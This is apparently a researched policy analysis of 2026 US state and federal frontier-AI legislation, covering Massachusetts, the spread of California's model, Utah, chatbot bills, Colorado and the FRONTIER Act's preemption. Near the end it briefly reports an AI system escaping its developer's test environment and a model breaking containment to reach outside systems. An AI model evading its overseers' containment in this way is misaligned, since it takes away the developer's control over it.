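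Finegold said at an Axios event in the autumn that AI regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). A photograph shows Anthropic's logo next to Axios's on the stage backdrop, so the company probably sponsored the event. Companies often build relationships with legislators by sponsoring their public appearances, but Finegold had been working on frontier-AI rules well before the event.

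Governor Maura Healey has not clearly taken a side. Her own economic development proposal did not include the safeguards, and she has been trying to attract AI companies and stop start-up founders from leaving the state. In September she called for federal regulation of AI, according to NewBostonPost's *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails 'Before It's Too Late'* (2026). She could still accept a state law until Congress acts, as Finegold does, or argue that the state should leave the matter to Congress.

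The Massachusetts House had not agreed to the Senate's provision by August, though some representatives had shown interest in the subject. *Amendment #166 to H5562* proposed frontier-AI rules for the House's version of the economic development bill. These rules were stricter than California's law on stolen model weights, because they counted unauthorised access to the weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody had been hurt.

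Supporters have tried to put public pressure on the negotiators. Ari Rosenthal, a teacher who co-founded the Massachusetts AI Action Network, set up a phone booth around Boston with the numbers of six legislators involved in deciding the bill's fate. He said people had used it for more than 1,000 conversations, according to Boston 25 News' *Mass. 'Future Booth' gives residents a direct line to lawmakers*. Critics of the bill told voters that more regulation could raise costs, slow innovation and make the state less attractive to AI businesses. The last argument may particularly appeal to Healey.

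### The outcome by December 2026

The proposal was still unresolved at the start of December. In mid-November the economic development bill was still with the six House and Senate negotiators, and NEPM reported no real urgency because they had until 5 January. Neither chamber held a recorded vote in the week of 23 to 27 November, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026). No agreement on the AI provisions appears to have been announced since.

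The delay is weak evidence that AI companies have blocked the bill. Boston 25 News' *Mass. senator says Beacon Hill 'paralysis' is delaying energy affordability bill* (2026) reported that 13 bills were stuck in such committees, including an energy bill whose negotiators had not met for 124 days. The legislature had also changed its rules in 2026 so that talks could continue after July, which removed the usual reason to finish in the summer.

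The AI rules are also a small part of a large bill. The Senate's version authorises $575.4 million in spending and allows two-family homes on residential land across the state, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026). The two chambers also disagree about electricity rates for new businesses, according to the Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation (2026). Negotiators could therefore drop the AI evaluations in exchange for something unrelated, even if no AI company had persuaded them to oppose the evaluations.

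If legislators do not agree by 5 January, the bill will die and supporters will have to start again next session. If they agree at the last moment, they will probably need to revise the start date for audits and evaluations, since 1 January will already have passed. A late agreement would also give Healey more power over the result, because legislators would have little time to respond to her objections.

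An obvious compromise would be to keep the yearly audit and drop the evaluations, which would give OpenAI roughly the law it asked for. That law would be weaker than the version the Senate passed in July but stronger than the committee's, which provided only for a study of audits. Even if Anthropic got everything it wanted, the result might not last, because its own draft federal bill would override some state laws on outside evaluation, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

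The public may eventually learn more about these negotiations than about those in California or New York. On 3 November, Massachusetts voters approved a ballot question that extends the state's public records law to the legislature and the governor's office. Senate President Karen Spilka has said there are details to work out, and the attorney general is reviewing whether the measure is constitutional. It is therefore unclear whether the new rules will cover what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google told the negotiators in 2026.

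## Whether other states copy the large ones, and what the copies contain

New York copied much of California's frontier law, and Illinois built on both. Smaller states have tried to follow, but few of their bills have become law. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 109 AI laws states had enacted by 1 July, when most legislatures had finished for the year. Illinois was the only state about to add a full frontier law that year, and Connecticut had adopted one narrow part of the California model.

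### Frontier bills in other states

| Bill | What it borrowed | Main differences from California's law | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4668 | mostly New York's original RAISE Act | third-party audits; coverage based on computing costs instead of revenue | left committee in September 2025; no final vote by mid-2026 |
| Utah HB 286 | California's thresholds and most of its definitions | child protection plans; earlier reports of stolen model weights | died in the House, March 2026 |
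| Nebraska LB 1083 | the $500 million threshold and published safety plans | child-safety plans for large chatbot providers | postponed indefinitely, April 2026 |
| Tennessee HB 1898 | published safety plans | child protection plans | not law by July 2026 |
| Minnesota HF 4532 | the original RAISE Act's "unreasonable risk" test | a private right of action | not law by July 2026 |
| Massachusetts S 2630 | California's text | very few | not passed; the Senate adopted stricter rules in another bill |
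| Connecticut SB 5 | California's thresholds and whistleblower protections | no safety frameworks, incident reports or audits | signed in 2026 |

None of these bills copies the final Illinois law, which passed too late in the year for most other legislatures to use.

Botero and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, call the spread of California's approach a "Sacramento effect". They found that most of the bills added something to California's text. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), for example, would have made developers report stolen model weights even if nobody had been hurt, which California and New York do not require. Its whistleblower section defined "employee" broadly, while California protects only staff who handle safety risks. The bill had no audit requirement and kept California's 15-day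 deadline for most incident reports.

Connecticut copied much less. Its law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds but does not require safety frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) also limits whistleblower protection to employees with responsibility for risk, much as California does. These employees can warn the state about a catastrophic risk, but the law does not require the developer to plan for it.

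CSIS suggested that the final version of SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect", leading legislators elsewhere to favour narrow disclosure duties. That fits New York's rewrite and the early Massachusetts bill. But the Massachusetts Senate voted for audits and independent evaluations in July, a month after the period CSIS studied, so any such effect did not stop legislators from trying to go further. Stricter bills are harder to enact, and so far only Illinois has added a major new duty to the shared template.

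States can end up with similar wording without copying one another. CSIS traces the threshold of 10^26 operations to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and notes that many of the same experts, companies and advocacy groups took part in several of these debates. Rishi Bommasani, for example, helped write the report Newsom commissioned and was vice-chair of a working group on the European Union's code of practice.

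The copying is also weak evidence that SB 53 works. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Charles Shipan and Craig Volden, 2008) distinguishes between learning from another government's results and simply imitating that government. Legislators in Nebraska and Utah introduced their bills within three weeks of SB 53 taking effect, so they had no results to learn from.

### Why Utah's bill died

A Utah House committee approved HB 286 by 8 votes to 0 on 27 January 2026 (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). But on 5 February the House "circled" the bill, meaning it postponed the vote (FastDemocracy, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, 2026). The bill never got a final vote, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it among the House bills that had not passed by 6 March.

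The White House sent its memo on 12 February, a week after the House circled the bill. The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs' one-sentence *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) calls the bill "unfixable" and says it goes against the administration's AI agenda, but gives no further reason. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) puts the memo a few days before Republican Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to circle the bill, which conflicts with the dates in FastDemocracy's record.

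If that record is right, private pressure may have caused the first delay, but the memo did not. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 15 February that White House officials had spent two weeks urging the bill's sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, not to move it forward. Those conversations began around the time the bill stalled. Utah's regular session lasts 45 days, so a month's delay was enough for the bill to fail. House Speaker Mike Schultz said afterwards that he understood the administration's concerns and that legislators would keep studying the proposal.

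The White House's reasons for objecting so strongly are less clear. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said officials had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had criticised California's similar law for contributing to a patchwork of state laws. Neither Axios nor KUER reported that an AI company had asked the White House to intervene.

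The White House's opposition to Utah's bill is a problem for OpenAI's strategy of getting states to pass matching laws. The bill was close to the California law that OpenAI wants other states to match, yet a source told Axios that the White House had offered no changes that would make it acceptable. The bill failed even though it also covered child protection, and Trump's executive order against state AI laws had made an exception for child safety. A Republican legislator therefore cannot assume that copying a moderate law will satisfy the administration.

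California, New York and Illinois all have Democratic governors, who risk little with their own voters by defying Trump. Texas and Florida, the second and third most populous states, have Republican governors and no comparable frontier law. Developers would have to obey the Democratic states' laws even if Republican states never passed their own. But Republicans in Congress might be less willing to adopt a standard that only Democratic governors had signed into law.

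Some Republicans disagree with the White House. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, said that regulation should be left to the states, and a group of Republican state legislators objected to the pressure in a joint letter that Mintz (2026) quoted. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5% in a Republican primary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Voters may have had other reasons to choose him, but opposing the White House on AI did not stop him from winning.

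Federal pressure also affects Democratic states. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that threats to withhold broadband funding made Virginia legislators hold back on AI bills. The pressure has not stopped Republican states from regulating AI in general. Brennen found that 61% of states under full Republican control had enacted some AI law by July, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

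### What happened with state privacy laws

Lehane points to state privacy law as the precedent for his strategy. California passed the first broad consumer privacy law in 2018, but most later states followed a weaker law Virginia passed in 2021. Virginia's law lets people see, correct and delete the data companies hold about them, and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and companies get 30 days to fix a violation before the state can sue.

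*Amazon wages secret war on Americans' privacy, documents show* (Jeffrey Dastin, Chris Kirkham and Aditya Kalra, Reuters, 2021) reported that Amazon drafted Virginia's privacy bill after increasing its political donations in the state tenfold over four years. Amazon called the premise of the story flawed.

Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and U.S. PIRG, later graded the laws in *The State of Privacy* (2024). They scored each one out of 100 on protections they considered important, such as limits on what companies can collect and a right for individuals to sue. Nearly half of the 14 laws got an F, and none got an A. California's did best, with a B+. The groups said every law except California's closely followed the model that Amazon and other companies had first drafted. Their 2025 edition covered 19 laws and again gave none an A.

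The grades measure the laws against what privacy advocates want, so a law that gets an F may still be better than no law. Virginians, for example, had few of these rights before 2021. But the grades show that a weak template can spread widely, even when a larger state has already passed a stronger law.

Companies argue that private lawsuits mostly produce costs. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that represents start-ups, says that a right to sue "invites bad-faith claims against small companies". It also makes the industry's usual complaint about a patchwork of state laws. Someone who accepts both points could reasonably prefer a modest law that many states share.

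Both arguments are weaker for frontier AI. Privacy laws cover many companies that have no legal department, while the revenue threshold in frontier laws exempts most start-ups from the main duties.

The two kinds of law also spread differently. In *Trading Up* (1995), political scientist David Vogel used the term "California effect" for cases where a large market's strict rules raise standards elsewhere. His main example was car emissions. Carmakers did not want to lose California's customers, so they learned to build cleaner cars, and other states and eventually Congress adopted similar standards. Federal law helped because it let other states copy California's stricter rules but not write their own, so copying could only raise the standard.

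Privacy law had no national minimum of that kind, so states could choose a weaker model than California's. Companies could also give Californians stronger rights without giving them to everyone else. Frontier developers are less able to treat states differently, so a weak copy of a frontier law does less harm.

As frontier laws have spread, they have also become stricter in some ways, for example through New York's reporting deadline and Illinois's audits. Maryland passed a privacy law in 2024 with much tighter limits on collecting data, but more than a dozen states had already passed milder ones, whereas the third frontier law was already a stricter one. Advocates of strong frontier rules are therefore in a better position than privacy advocates were, provided that the next states copy Illinois rather than California.

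### The chatbot bills that Google supported

Chatbot laws have spread much faster than frontier laws. In 2026, eight Republican-controlled and six Democratic-controlled states had enacted them by July, according to Brennen. Many aim to protect children from sexual content and encouragement to self-harm.

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with a similar law in Oregon. The six bills were more lenient in three main ways:

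- All except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could help companies such as Google and Meta.
- They limited lawsuits, in some cases leaving enforcement entirely to the attorney general. Oregon lets individuals sue.
- They narrowed the circumstances in which a company had to treat a user as a child.

Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska. Transformer wrote that the similar exemptions suggested some coordination. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google had been consistent about what it wanted when it worked with legislators on particular provisions. Such consistency could produce similar bills without a shared draft.

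The evidence of Google's involvement is stronger in Colorado. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (NPR, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said Google had worked on the bill with Healthier Colorado, a nonprofit. A Republican legislator, also anonymous, said a Google lobbyist had offered them the bill to sponsor. Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter died by suicide after using Character.AI's chatbots, said one of the sponsors had promised her a chance to give input, but she then heard nothing for weeks and legislators introduced the bill without her.

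Colorado's final law exempts 12 categories of chatbot, including those in search engines and those designed mainly for developers or researchers. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project told NPR that the makers of ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude might all claim an exemption. Such a claim looks doubtful for a product the public uses as widely as ChatGPT, but an unclear exemption still makes enforcement harder. Sean Camacho, a sponsor of the bill, said it was meant to stop chatbots from forming intimate relationships with children, and that it needed exemptions for ordinary commercial uses such as insurance or car repair.

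Here, copying spread a weaker version of another state's law. Research on model legislation helps explain how this happens. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that legislators with less time, staff and experience relied more on draft laws from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings companies and conservative legislators together. A small state's part-time legislators might likewise welcome a ready-made AI bill, whether from Google or a safety group.

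Nebraska considered both kinds of bill in the same session. Seven people besides the sponsor testified for the frontier bill, LB 1083, including representatives of the Secure AI Project and the state attorney general's office. The Nebraska Legislature's record lists no opponents. Senator Tanya Storer made LB 1083 her priority bill, but legislators postponed it indefinitely on 17 April, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026).

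The chatbot bill that Google supported did become law. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) shows that legislators added it to a farm data privacy bill that Senator Jacobson had introduced at the governor's request, and that the governor approved the combined bill on 14 April. Google's support may have helped, but attaching the text to a bill the governor already wanted would also have helped. These records show no sign that Google opposed the frontier bill.

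### Colorado's retreat from its 2024 law

Other states did not follow Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, which covered discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions about jobs, housing, healthcare and insurance. The law required developers and businesses using these systems to take reasonable steps to prevent discrimination, and it also required regular risk assessments. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it, according to Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025). Connecticut's version failed to become law in both 2024 and 2025.

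Colorado then replaced its own law before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new one, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It mainly requires businesses to tell people when automated systems influence major decisions about them. It drops the risk assessments and the duty to prevent discrimination, and only the attorney general can enforce it.

Westword (2026) reported that Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent. A task force that Polis set up on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce negotiated most of the new text in meetings that were not fully public. But the task force included a consumer health group, which defended the result as a compromise. Legislators also made the draft stricter in one respect, by giving businesses 60 days instead of 90 to correct violations and ending that right in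 2030 unless legislators renew it.

The 2024 law also faced pressure besides lobbying. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Department of Justice had challenged it in court, and in April the state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement. Rodriguez also cited the Trump administration's opposition to AI regulation. These other pressures make it hard to tell how much of the original law would have survived if companies had only lobbied against it.

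A similar lawsuit could threaten a frontier law, and a ruling against one state's law could weaken others with the same text. Repealing the frontier laws through lobbying would probably be harder, because companies would have to persuade legislators in three large states and would have fewer allies. Colorado's 2024 law affected employers, insurers and other businesses that merely used AI, which gave the state's chamber of commerce a strong reason to seek changes. The frontier laws place no duties on those businesses unless they train frontier models.

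## Federal law: whether it would set a minimum or a maximum for the states

An Act of Congress could override every state's frontier law. The White House, Andreessen Horowitz and trade groups such as CCIA want one national rule to replace the state laws. President Trump said in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Congress has not yet agreed on such a rule, and its members disagree about whether states should be able to set stricter ones.

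### The case for one national rule

A dangerous model threatens people everywhere, no matter which state its developer works in. In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with foreign policy and national security implications, and argued that states should not regulate it, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. State rules can also harm people in other states. If an evaluation required by Massachusetts law delayed a model that banks and hospitals needed to defend their computers, people in the other 49 states would wait too, though they had no vote on the law. The federal government also has specialist testers and classified information that states lack.

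These are good reasons to have a federal rule, but weaker reasons to remove state rules before one exists. Around the start of June 2026, Trump signed an order that made federal reviews of new frontier models voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress had cancelled the state laws that month without adding federal ones, developers would have had almost no binding frontier-safety duties in the United States.

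CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, puts more weight on cost. Keith reported that Schruers told a panel on 1 December that inconsistent state rules fall hardest on smaller businesses and could lead some services to leave a state. His example was online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they can use to do so. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers all state AI laws, and the argument about small firms applies mostly to laws that lack the frontier laws' revenue threshold.

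On 16 June 2026, 203 state legislators asked Congress to remove preemption from a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The signers were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They warned that a freeze on state laws would severely limit what legislators could do while AI was advancing quickly.

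Almost as many Republicans as Democrats signed the letter, so it is hard to dismiss as partisan opposition to Trump. But its warning about speed does not answer the national security argument, which some state legislators partly accept. Doug Fiefia, who plans to reintroduce his Utah frontier bill, told the December panel that the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines and that states should keep authority over issues such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online.

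### What the executive order achieved

The administration first tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some funding from a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws the Commerce Department considered "onerous".

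An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force still has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or with existing federal law. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, has made this objection to each of the administration's attempts to override state laws.

So far the administration's threats and lawsuits have worked mainly by making legislators cautious, as in Virginia and Colorado. But the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline to identify onerous state laws, according to MultiState. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also pushed back against the administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

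In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as a proposal in late November. New York and Illinois enacted their frontier laws after Trump signed the order, so the order did not stop the large Democratic states from legislating.

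### Floors and ceilings

Congress can override state law in two main ways. Floor preemption sets a national minimum and lets states be stricter. Ceiling preemption sets a maximum, so a state cannot enforce stricter rules on the same subject.

Suppose Massachusetts enacts its Senate's proposal for an independent evaluation at least every 120 days, and Congress requires one every six months. If the federal rule is a minimum, the stricter Massachusetts requirement would survive. If it is a maximum, Massachusetts could no longer enforce its requirement, and developers could drop to two evaluations a year.

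A federal minimum would give the companies much less than they want from preemption. It would displace only the weaker state laws, which a company that met the federal minimum would usually satisfy anyway. A developer that used a single process nationwide could still have to design it around the law of the strictest large state.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan's draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. The Business Software Alliance and another technology trade group supported it, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO were among the groups that scrutinised its preemption clause (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a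 federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

On 23 July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The change won over some critics. Charlie Bullock of LawAI had called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but argued that its "sweeping preemption" meant it would do more harm than good (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). He called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", in a collection of comments that Trahan's office selected and published to promote the bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*), though several of the groups quoted there said the bill still had flaws.

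The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Developers in the higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below them.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
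| Large frontier developer | over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | published safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration |
| Very large frontier developer | over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | ongoing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

The last duty goes well beyond the Illinois audit. The Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations, and each very large developer would have to hire one. The verifier would see unredacted records and judge whether the company's framework and safeguards were adequate, including for models the company used only internally. It would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to say how it would act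 on the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to assess whether that was enough.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use, provisionally for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. A company that ignored the order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. None of the enacted state laws gives officials this power.

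The bill would also restore some of the protections that California and New York gave up. Developers would have to report stolen model weights and any loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. This requirement would very probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas state laws leave most of a framework's content to the developer.

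Verifiers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a less demanding test than it appears. On a simple reading, a model with $200 billion in expected benefits could pass despite a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, because the expected loss is only $100 billion. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, which could leave dangerous models uncovered if developers learned to build them with less computing power.

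There may also be too few qualified verifiers. The conservative newsletter amuse argues that replacing many uncertain state demands with "one expensive bottleneck" would not help competition. The bill would require yearly reports on the verifiers' capacity and independence, but the reports would not increase the number of verifiers. The newsletter suggests requiring waiting times to be published and letting developers take valid evidence from one verifier to another.

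### What Section 9 would take from the states

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules.

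The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill covers laws that states have already enacted. The sponsors evidently meant it to, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. State whistleblower protections would probably survive, because Section 9 covers disclosures by developers and does not mention their employees.

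The federal bill would preempt the Massachusetts evaluation duty, and some companies would have no equivalent federal duty. For example, a developer that earned $1 billion a year would be well above the states' usual $500 million threshold. But its $3 billion in revenue over three years would be below the federal threshold for outside verification, so it would need only a compliance audit. The incident-reporting clause is broader because it covers incidents involving any AI model. A state could not require reports from developers whose models are below 10^26 operations, even though the federal bill itself would not require those reports.

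The bill's limits on states would also take effect before the federal requirements that would replace state laws. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the limits would apply immediately, because Section 9 has no delayed start. The federal system for incident reports could take until 28 August, and large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish frameworks and arrange audits. Very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government had licensed the first one with capacity to take a client. California already requires frameworks, so the public could have less protection than before for up to a year. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, called in July for Congress to keep state laws in place until their federal replacements were ready.

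The July text also sets no expiry date for preemption. At the December panel, Fiefia criticised a three-year limit on state laws, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI", but that limit comes from the June draft. The FRONTIER Act would restrict states on fewer subjects, but would do so until Congress changed the law.

### Trahan's November proposal

On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would turn Section 9 into floor preemption, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand and weaker ones would be overridden. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

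Trahan has not released the full text, so it is unclear who would decide whether a state law was more protective. Suppose a state required incident reports within 48 hours, but only after someone had been hurt. Its deadline would be stricter than the federal 72 hours, but its definition of an incident would be weaker. A court that compared whole laws might keep or reject the entire state law, while one that compared individual provisions could keep the state deadline and apply the federal definition. Comparing individual provisions would protect strict state rules better, though companies would have to follow a mixture of the two laws.

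### Congress in December 2026

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no later action as of September. That month, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December on a package of AI bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). No vote on the bill appears to have followed. If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

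Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. This makes a federal maximum less likely. Representative Ted Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Axios expected a Democratic House to prefer the party's own framework to Trahan's bipartisan one.

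But Democrats cannot enact a federal minimum alone. They would need four more votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and they are well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. Trump has asked for a single national standard, which a minimum would not provide. Fiefia and Butler both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November, so several more states may be able to pass frontier laws while Congress debates.

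### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of Congress

OpenAI's federal position is stricter than its advice to the states. In July, Lehane wrote that many provisions in Obernolte and Trahan's draft were "thoughtful and worthy of support". In September the Washington Examiner reported that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing regulatory provisions in the FRONTIER Act, according to amuse. The bill would require licensed outsiders to judge the largest developers' safeguards at least twice a year, but OpenAI asked Massachusetts to require no more than a yearly compliance audit.

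OpenAI's view that technical reviews belong at the federal level only partly explains the difference, because the FRONTIER Act would give most of that work to private verifiers. Supporting strict verification in Congress also puts little burden on OpenAI unless Congress acts, while a Massachusetts law could bind the company much sooner.

Anthropic campaigned for independent evaluations in Massachusetts while sharing a draft federal bill that would override some state laws on such evaluations. The draft, which leaked in October 2026, would require large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo regular reviews by registered evaluators. According to Baker Botts, the government could block a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.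 Other federal agencies could not suspend a model.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy in his newsletter thezvi, considered the draft weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that officials should be able to stop a dangerous model first and defend the decision in court afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would work roughly that way. He also thought Anthropic had made a bad opening offer by proposing a compromise on preemption just as political support for regulation was growing.

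Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft was an early version for discussion and did not include everything the company wanted. He repeated that Anthropic's condition was a very strong federal standard, and added that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". The draft would let states keep their laws on child protection, whistleblowers and common-law liability. Cimino promised to revise it to make clearer that states keep an important role in areas such as standards for independent evaluators.

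That promise is a concession to the most important criticism, because the draft as written could have undone what Anthropic was asking Massachusetts to pass. Cimino defended the casualty and damage thresholds less firmly, saying they came from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them.

Mowshowitz was too harsh in saying that the thresholds meant an incident like the Hugging Face attack would trigger nothing. Cimino said the draft would require a report whenever a model broke containment and gained access to outside systems. The high thresholds would still have prevented the government from blocking the model. Mowshowitz praised the draft for letting a court halt a model's internal use, though the FRONTIER Act already gave the Secretary of Commerce a similar power.

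### Whether matching state laws help or hurt

State laws have probably made the federal proposals stronger. IAPP's *A view from DC* observed that the June draft, which appeared soon after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, built on that bill's audit requirement and greatly expanded it. Events must have influenced the proposals too. When the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, Representative Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's test environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

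But this supports Anthropic's strategy better than OpenAI's, because if Illinois had only matched California and New York, the sponsors would have had no state audit law to build on.

Congress has also learned from matching state laws which subjects to take over. The three subjects in Section 9 are almost the same as the three elements that Lehane wants every state to adopt. When states regulate the same subjects in similar words, Congress can more easily write a clause that replaces all their laws. Conversely, Andy Jung of TechFreedom said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because the state laws differ.

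The July version of the FRONTIER Act would set a high maximum for the states, and many safety advocates were willing to consider it. The risk for them is that Congress could keep Section 9 and weaken the rest. Companies would then need to get the verification duty removed only once, and no state could restore it. Under Trahan's federal minimum, Massachusetts or Illinois could still require what Congress had left out, so a weak federal law would do much less damage.
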